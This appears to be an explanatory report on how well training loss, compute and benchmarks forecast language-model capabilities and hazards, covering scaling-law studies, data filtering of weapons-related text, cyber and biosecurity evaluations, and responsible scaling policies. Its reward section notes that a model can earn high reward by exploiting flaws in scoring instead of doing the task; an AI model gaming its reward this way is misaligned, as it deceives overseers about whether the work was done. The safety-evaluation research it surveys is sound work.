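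Outsiders can compare losses if developers measure them on the same text and correct for differences in tokens, but rewards on private tasks have no such common reference. For example, a model that passes 90 per cent of a developer's easy tasks and 30 per cent of the hard ones averages 60 per cent if the two kinds are equally common and 78 per cent if four-fifths of the tasks are easy.

The reward may also measure the wrong thing. 极客慢生活 (2026) points out in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* that a model can earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. When no program can check an answer, developers often train a second model to imitate people's preferences and use its ratings as the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the results depend on the square root of the logarithm of the amount of preference data used to train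 that second model. Going from 1,000 to 1 million examples would multiply that term by only about 1.4. Two developers could report identical reward curves even if one of them used a much less accurate model to rate the answers.

Rating models against each other might make rewards easier to forecast. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that Elo scores, ratings best known from chess, were much more predictable than average reward in two video-game environments. Its scaling laws held for up to about 100 times more compute. The experiments did not involve language models. Comparing developers this way would still require their models to attempt the same tasks.

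## How well training compute tracks capability across developers

Across many finished models, training compute predicts capability well within a family of similar models but much less well between families. Even Gopher and Chinchilla, which had the same developer and the same compute budget, differed in ability, and models from different developers can differ more. Losses and rewards are hard to compare between companies because each company measures them on its own text and tasks. Compute looks easier to compare, since an arithmetic operation is much the same everywhere.

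### Ability factors

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 base models from 21 families without training any new ones. A family, such as Llama 2, is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in a similar way. The researchers collected each model's scores on eight benchmarks, which covered areas including knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible.

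Three of these sums, or factors, accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80 per cent. The first averages all the benchmarks and represents general ability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects coding.

Within a family, the factors rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

S is a model's value on one factor, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. For the first factor, the line accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation within each family. But most families contain only three to five models, and a straight line often fits so few points well.

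The differences in θ and ν represent compute efficiency. Ruan and colleagues express them as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model. In an invented example with base-10 logarithms, Llama 2 has a θ of 2 and a ν of −40, so 10²³ FLOP gives an S of 6. Another family has a θ of 3 and a ν of −62, so the same compute gives an S of 7. A Llama 2 model would need 10^23.5 FLOP to reach 7, so the second family is about three times as efficient at this budget. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the second family reaches an S of 10, which would take Llama 2 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is ten times as efficient. An efficiency multiplier measured for a developer at one compute budget can therefore be wrong at another.

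To test the factors as predictors, Ruan and colleagues took four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and three-digit subtraction. For the two language tasks, they fitted S-shaped curves to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves only to models trained with less than about a quarter of that compute. Predictions from the factors were accurate, while those from training compute were much worse on every task, probably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability in different model families. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and that September they found that the predictions remained accurate for 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1.

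The factors also predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a set of tasks in which models act over many steps. Ruan and colleagues had fitted the curve only to weaker models. They could not have used compute to predict these scores because neither developer had published it. But they tested the curve on only two models here, and today's agents attempt much longer tasks.

All of these forecasts start from a model's benchmark scores, so a developer could make them mid-run by testing a checkpoint. Someone who knows only the model's compute also needs θ and ν for its family, which are unavailable if the developer has changed its methods since its last models.

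### What a given budget can reach

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what the best post-training can get out of a base model with a given pretraining budget. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and 2,400 new ones. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models with the same compute fall below, using an S-shaped curve:

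q(z) = y0 + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, and y0, H, a and b are constants for each benchmark. The researchers chose the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because a few unusual models would otherwise determine the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Subject | Reachable score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8 |
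| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 |

These are estimates of what a developer could reach, and most models with that much compute score lower.

To test whether the curves hold for newer models, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. Each curve was meant to have 98 per cent of models below it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of that.

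Compute explains only part of this accuracy. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. On a measure that also counts how far scores lie from the line, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth. The tests covered only compute budgets found in both periods, so they show that the curves hold for a few months, but not whether they extend to larger models.

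Mathematics was the clearest exception. Newer models kept scoring above the old curve on MATH Level 5. They also do so in the new evaluations, which run to March 2026, mainly when trained with a lot of compute. In a separate analysis by size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Some of that rise probably reflects more compute, because developers now train small models on much more text. Even so, training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 53.9 per cent in the table may be far too low for a recent model.

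Post-training also adds less to knowledge scores than to mathematics scores. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the score reachable with post-training, but they were well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, whereas the reachable score rose much more consistently with compute. So compute predicted the reachable score better than it predicted a particular base model's score.

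Zhang and colleagues repeated the factor analysis on their own data and found that only the first factor clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the other two generally rose as well, but they compared models within families, where the training recipe stays nearly the same. Across developers, compute seems to be of some use for predicting a model's general level, but of little use for predicting its mix of skills.

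### Gains from better data and better models

A fixed amount of compute has produced more capable models each year, and Patel and Han (2026) investigated why in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, which includes the architecture, optimiser and training settings, and a public text dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

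They then trained small models with combinations of recipes and data from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Comparing their losses would have been unfair because the training texts differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, since simply adding a data effect and a model effect accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. If they are fully independent, they multiply to a gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

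The split could be quite different for a frontier model, which takes about ten million times as much compute. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many changes to model design also matter mainly because they let developers train larger models without instability or memory shortages, a benefit that barely shows up in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

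*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that as developers use more and faster chips, keeping those chips busy takes constant engineering work. If a company trains a larger model than last year at the same share of its chips' peak speed, an outsider sees more compute and no improvement in methods, even though the larger run would have been impossible without that work.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year, a much faster improvement than 1.9 times a year. Their estimate covers finished models, so it can include gains from post-training, while Patel and Han studied only pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better algorithms, data and training techniques together. Estimates also depend on the starting point. If a developer trained an early model inefficiently, later developers can match it with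 far less compute, which makes progress look faster than it was among the most efficient developers.

The share of capability growth that comes from better methods rather than more compute depends heavily on which estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is right. Suppose the largest training runs use four times as much compute each year. If methods also become six times as efficient each year, the combined effect is equivalent to 24 times as much compute, and methods account for 56 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods become only 1.9 times as efficient, they account for 32 per cent.

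A single change of method can matter a lot. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. These figures don't separate the effect of method from that of compute, because developers were also using more compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers. But a forecast based on the compute trend for non-reasoning models would have badly underestimated the frontier.

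### The same compute in different years

The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed with 2024 methods to match the result of a 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run, if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.9 or 6 a year.

| Year of the run | Equivalent at 1.9 times a year | Equivalent at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
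| 2027 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |

By 2026 the two assumptions differ by a factor of ten. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a capability score (an invented figure), the 2026 model with the same reported compute as the 2024 one would score 5.6 points higher at the slower rate and 15.6 points higher at the faster rate.

Matching the 2024 model in 2026 would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slower rate and 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the faster one.

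Developers can also differ in how efficiently they use compute within a single year. If one developer's methods are a year ahead of another's, its run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to a run of between 9.5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by its competitor. Developers keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider can't tell from the compute figures which of them is ahead, or by how much.

### Anthropic's compute disclosure

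On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan repeated the statement in the article on Anthropic's loss, published the same day.

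Anthropic contacted the business professor Ethan Mollick about an article on Claude 3.7. According to a note by Mollick, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It also said that future models would be much bigger.

Outside estimates for those later models were mostly higher than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess of around 10²⁷ FLOP for the larger Mythos by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and notes that this roughly matched the long-term trend in training compute.

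The disclosure counts against Nesov's guess more than Greenblatt's. Nesov now thinks some Opus models are likely to be below 10²⁶ FLOP, but points out that the disclosure's "most" allows for Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to be above it. The figures may also cover different things. Nesov was estimating pretraining alone, while backslashN reports that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. If so, Nesov's overestimate is larger than a direct comparison suggests.

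Greenblatt based his guess on Anthropic's total supply of compute, which is a poor guide to the size of any one training run. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs two dollars an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 140 million dollars, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. The rest can go to serving customers, running experiments and training other models.

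Even the number of operations can be ambiguous. Nesov originally assumed that Anthropic trained in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Many chips do FP8 operations about twice as fast as operations in BF16, a more precise 16-bit format. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic used BF16 and about half as many chips as first assumed. Half the chips at half the speed would do a quarter of the operations in the same time, or about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the number format accounts for half of the fall in Nesov's estimate, so someone comparing two developers' compute would need to know which format each had used.

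McCandlish argues that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expected, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures, and that it now favours a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure fits the evidence that efficiency varies between developers and improves quickly, but it can't show by how much, because it gives only one upper limit on compute for an unnamed majority of the company's models. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore plot Claude's capability against its compute.

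Nesov tries to fill the gap with guesses. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods that became available later in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, a developer using those methods could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer without them would still need the full 3 × 10²⁶.

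## Evidence on hazardous capabilities

Training compute is a poor predictor of a model's mix of skills, and hazardous knowledge is a small part of that mix. Developers can remove much of this knowledge while barely changing a model's compute or general test scores. Tests of finished models measure hazardous capabilities more directly, but few exist, and the best models now answer nearly every question correctly on many of those.

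### Removing hazardous text from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP per run. One model trained on ordinary web text, followed by a final phase with more scientific and instructional material. For the others, the researchers first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

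Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. A milder version used the same word list in the main phase, but in the final phase it also used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that matched the list. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

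They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on both. The table compares three of the models.

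| Test | No filter | Word list in both phases | Classifier in final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

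On the harder biology test, filtering reduced scores to about chance. Scores on general tests changed by less than two points, except on LAMBADA, where one filtered model scored seven points higher. A forecast based on compute would have been the same for all three models. The missing knowledge was hard to restore: the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazard-related text.

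O'Brien and colleagues compared the models on benchmarks, not on loss, and the difference might not show up in an average loss. Suppose one token in 1,000 of the held-out text concerns hazardous biology, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by 1.0, which cuts the typical probability of the true token by almost two-thirds. The average loss then rises by only 0.001, half the difference between GPT-4o and o3. If the held-out text is a company's own code, as it is for OpenAI and Anthropic, the loss might not change at all.

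Loss on text about the hazardous subject is much more informative than overall loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured it directly, using medicine as a stand-in because the models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. When individual medical tokens were filtered out of the training data, an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's loss on medical articles with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered out, it needed about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, so the gap between a model's general capability and its capability in a filtered subject may be wider in larger models.

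Filtering directly affects the loss, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable decline in other subjects.

Frontier developers also filter their data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic in which they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to chance. For example, a model that scored 55 per cent where guessing gives 25 would drop to about 45. O'Brien and colleagues note that several developers have mentioned such filtering without saying precisely what they removed or how much. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far a model's hazardous knowledge falls below its general level.

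### Knowledge tests that models have outgrown

Without heavy filtering, hazard-related knowledge has tended to rise with general capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area AISI tested over two years. On AISI's question sets, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Frontier models have since far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry.

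The relationship is loose, however. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, a programming model, with open models it describes as similarly capable. CWM scored 78.1 per cent on hazard-related biology and 64.6 on chemistry, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4 and 76.5. The margins of error are about 2 points in biology and 4 in chemistry, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps.

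General science scores can also overstate how dangerous a model is. *FUSE* (2026) introduces a set of 3,773 biology and chemistry questions and separates those tied to specific hazards, or to the skills that enable them, from general science. Accuracy on the enabling questions was lower than on the full set by as much as 16.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14.8 for Kimi K3. The drop was smaller for other models, so forecasters can't correct the general score by subtracting a fixed amount.

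Many of these tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that every frontier model tested significantly outscored human experts on a proxy for chemical-weapons knowledge, and that scores were near the ceiling across model families and sizes. In April 2026, pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 beat all the expert scores on question-and-answer tests run by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Once most models score near the top, a flat trend may mean either that hazardous capabilities have stopped growing or that the test is too easy to measure further growth.

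Researchers also disagree about what a high score means. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concludes that the scores show lower barriers to chemical weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies another model, argues that accuracy on WMDP-Chem, the chemistry counterpart of WMDP-Bio, does not by itself demonstrate operational capability. Beam's developer benefits from this more reassuring interpretation, but its argument is better because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model can guide somebody through practical work. AISI and O'Brien and colleagues give similar warnings about their own tests.

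### Cyber tasks and the shortage of measurements

Cyber tests are closer to the actual harm because the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a real program or network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's time horizon, as METR does for software. AISI defines this as the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes when AISI limited the model to 2.5 million tokens per task.

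In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The time horizon would grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

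OpenAI's loss gave little sign of this progress. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses but came about 14 months apart, long enough for the time horizon to grow about eightfold at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Pachocki associates major advances in cybersecurity with losses below 0.80, but GPT-5.5, with a loss of nearly 0.88, succeeded every time on five of AISI's six longest tasks, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

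General capability was a better guide to cyber capability. AISI calculates from METR's measurements that the time horizon for ordinary software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period. Software engineering and hacking share many skills, so their rates are more likely to match than those of less closely related capabilities. The similar rates also don't show that a model's software score would accurately predict its cyber score.

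The cyber trend rests on few measurements. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few of those have timings from real people. The trend also depends on a small number of models, although the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. The suite's longest task is only 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completes all six long tasks every time, so the suite has little room left to measure further progress.

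### Forecasting how agents will score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict scores on cyber and other agent tasks almost a year ahead. They first compared six methods on 38 older models, repeatedly fitting each method to earlier models and using it to predict the scores of the best later ones. Two methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four used a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from release date or the logarithm of compute, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measure was either the first factor in benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues had also used, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

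| Intermediate measure | Error from compute (points) | Error from release date (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These are typical errors (root mean square) on six ordinary benchmarks. Release date gave the two best results, probably because it reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. For their real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used release date followed by Elo rating, since developers no longer publish the compute of most frontier models. Their forecast therefore doesn't test whether compute or loss predicts hazardous capabilities.

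They made a low forecast for agents with simple tools and a high one for agents with the best publicly known set-ups. For January 2026, the low and high forecasts were 55 and 66 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, and 54 and 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research on which 1 represents expert performance, they forecast 0.73. They expected the best agents to reach 90 per cent on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

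AISI's results suggest that the cyber forecast was too low, though they aren't conclusive because AISI's tasks differ from Cybench's. By May 2026, two models had success rates close to 100 per cent on AISI's longest tasks, even with simple tools and a tight limit on tokens. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length. The same change made compute trends and OpenAI's loss misleading. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time were also too long, so forecasters who extended recent cyber trends have tended to underestimate later progress.

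### Harm depends on tools and users

A model's score on an agent task depends partly on the software around it. With Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The best public set-up solved 62.2 per cent using the same model, with the same training loss and compute.

Extra computation has a similar effect. AISI also runs simulated attacks on small corporate networks, in which models can use up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks scores would keep rising with more. An updated checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint that AISI had tested was weaker, so the results of a hazard test on one checkpoint can be out of date before the public hears of a new model.

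Tools can supply knowledge that a model lacks. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on hazard-related questions. In that case, a high loss on the hazardous subject would have been falsely reassuring, though a user who had the passage would also need the model less.

The most direct studies measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes such trials in its guide *Frontier Capability Assessments*. One group of novices attempts a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with a model, and another attempts it with ordinary resources. The difference in success between the groups is the model's contribution. The result depends on who takes part, and the trial removes some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting access to a laboratory.

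These trials are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. Forecasters therefore have very few results to compare with loss or compute. Tests without human participants are cheaper but harder to interpret. AISI reports that models have become considerably better at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but SecureBio found GPT-5.5's results on agent tasks less conclusive than its results on questions.

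### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A developer may also miss a hazard because the harmful behaviour is rare. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests in a test may comply with one of the millions it receives after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from the probability that each request produces the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the model refuses on the first try. They found that the highest probabilities follow

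−log(Q(n)) = K × n^(−k)

Here K and k are constants, and one request in n has a probability of Q(n) or higher. The formula has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates, with the number of requests in place of compute. The researchers fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1 in 100 requests each succeed with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the value by 0.75. Extending this trend two more steps, to 100,000 requests, gives 3.89, which corresponds to a probability of about 2 per cent. The developer should therefore expect one request among 100,000 to succeed about 2 per cent of the time, although no request in the test came close to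 that rate.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all their settings, however, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a simpler method. The new method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases and the simpler one in 72 per cent.

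The forecasts assume that requests after release resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt when they fail. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a fixed harmful answer or keyword, which is only a rough guide to whether the model gives useful help. Above all, the method extrapolates from few requests to many for a model that already exists. It doesn't use loss or compute, and it doesn't predict how the probabilities will change during the rest of training.

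### Effective compute as a trigger for tests

Developers can't reliably forecast hazardous capabilities, so their safety policies have tied the timing of tests for them to growth in general capability. Several policies measured that growth in effective compute, the training compute that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment when automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute of the last comprehensively assessed model. It also called for one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted months because it had no more precise way to measure the effect of those improvements. Google DeepMind originally aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective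 compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

The multiples correspond to short periods. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, developers reach a fourfold trigger about every five months and a sixfold one about every seven. At the slower rate from Patel and Han's experiments, the intervals are about eight and eleven months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a passage in which Anthropic once put the growth at roughly 35 times a year between 2018 and 2024, which would make the fourfold interval less than five months. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double in about the same time.

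Anthropic's trigger was better suited to detecting hazard than raw compute would have been, because it relied on test results and so could detect a jump in capabilities from reinforcement learning that left pretraining loss unchanged. Someone who knows only a model's loss and FLOP can't apply it, because they don't have those test results.

The current policies put more weight on judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines thresholds by what a model would enable people to do, and requires reports that explain the company's reasoning about risk. It says that Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It uses effective compute in an example of what it would mean for AI research to double the pace of progress. If compute and algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, effective compute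 would grow by a factor of 9, and at double the pace it would grow by a factor of about 81.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that includes early-warning tests, a broader analysis of each model's capabilities, and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

Loss and compute can still help developers decide which models to examine. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may track perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, and investigate if it departs sharply from the pattern in earlier models. Some may also skip the assessments for models trained with less than a certain number of FLOP. The Forum's guide makes an exception for models with specialised capabilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

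### Biological design models

Biological design models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules. They can become hazardous with far less compute than a general language model because all of their training is on one subject. If a language model were trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and a thousandth of that went to biology, a specialised model could match its biology training compute with 10²³ FLOP. The two models would learn different things, but the specialised one could easily fall below a compute threshold set for general models.

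The losses of DNA and protein models are not comparable with those of language models either. DNA has four letters, so a model that has learned nothing and gives each an equal probability has a loss of 1.39 per letter. For proteins, which have 20 standard amino acids, the equivalent loss is 3.00 per amino acid. OpenAI's loss of 0.76 on code therefore can't be used to judge a DNA or protein model.

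Training data may be a better warning sign. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, describes biological data as the leading indicator of new capabilities. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures, so a new high-quality dataset could matter more than a larger training run.

Developers of these models also rely on filtering. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson discuss Evo 2, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but that its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge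 in some cases. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues were much more resistant to fine-tuning, so their result may not carry over to biological models.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds safeguards in only 1.4 per cent of notable biological models that are not language models, compared with 95 per cent of frontier language models. A general model could also gain hazardous abilities by using or rebuilding these specialised models. AISI has tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological models from limited information, which depends on programming skill as well as knowledge of biology.

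## What a regulator could infer from reported loss and compute

Suppose a regulator receives the following report on a language model 60 per cent of the way through pretraining. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Compute so far | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Planned pretraining compute | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Loss after 15, 30, 45 and 60 per cent of the run | 0.933, 0.871, 0.840, 0.820 |
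| Final losses of the developer's two previous models | 0.88, then 0.83 |

A regulator that wants to know whether the finished model will be dangerous has to forecast the final loss, then the base model's test scores, then the effect of post-training, and finally the hazardous capabilities.

### Working through the short report

The four reported losses fit a simple curve:

loss = 0.60 + 0.1887 × x^(−0.3)

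Here x is the fraction of the planned run that the developer has completed. At the end of the run, where x is 1, the curve gives a loss of 0.789, assuming the learning rate never changes. Suppose instead that the rate has been constant so far and will fall steadily to zero over the last fifth of the run. In the formula from Tissue and colleagues, those last steps count for half as much on average, so x reaches only 0.9 and the curve gives a loss of 0.795. Lowering the rate also brings an extra drop in loss. If that drop is 0.03, the final loss is 0.765.

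The two forecasts differ by only 3 per cent, but at the rate of improvement Magic measured on its private code, lowering the loss by that much would take almost six times as much compute. If the developer has been lowering the learning rate since early in the run, the reported losses already include part of the extra drop, and the final loss will probably be closer to 0.789. Allowing for a further error of 1 per cent either way, the regulator should expect a final loss between about 0.76 and 0.80. Knowing the learning-rate schedule would remove most of this uncertainty.

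The developer could also change the planned compute. If it makes the run 50% longer and lowers the learning rate over the same number of steps at the end, the final loss falls to 0.741. The regulator could not foresee this change from the loss curve so far.

The new base model's loss should be 0.03 to 0.07 lower than the last one's, compared with a drop of 0.05 between the two earlier models. The new model will probably be better at most tasks that resemble the held-out text, but the regulator can't turn this into a score on any particular test. Even with test scores from 16 smaller models in the same family, forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues missed by about 4 percentage points on average. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, forecasts from loss within a single run missed by 5.9 points on average and by 13.1 on the worst test. The regulator has no base-model scores, so its errors would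 probably be larger.

A change in the training data could undermine even the general conclusion that a model with lower loss is more capable. If the held-out text is code and the new model was trained on twice as much code as the last one, its loss could fall without much improvement in its other abilities.

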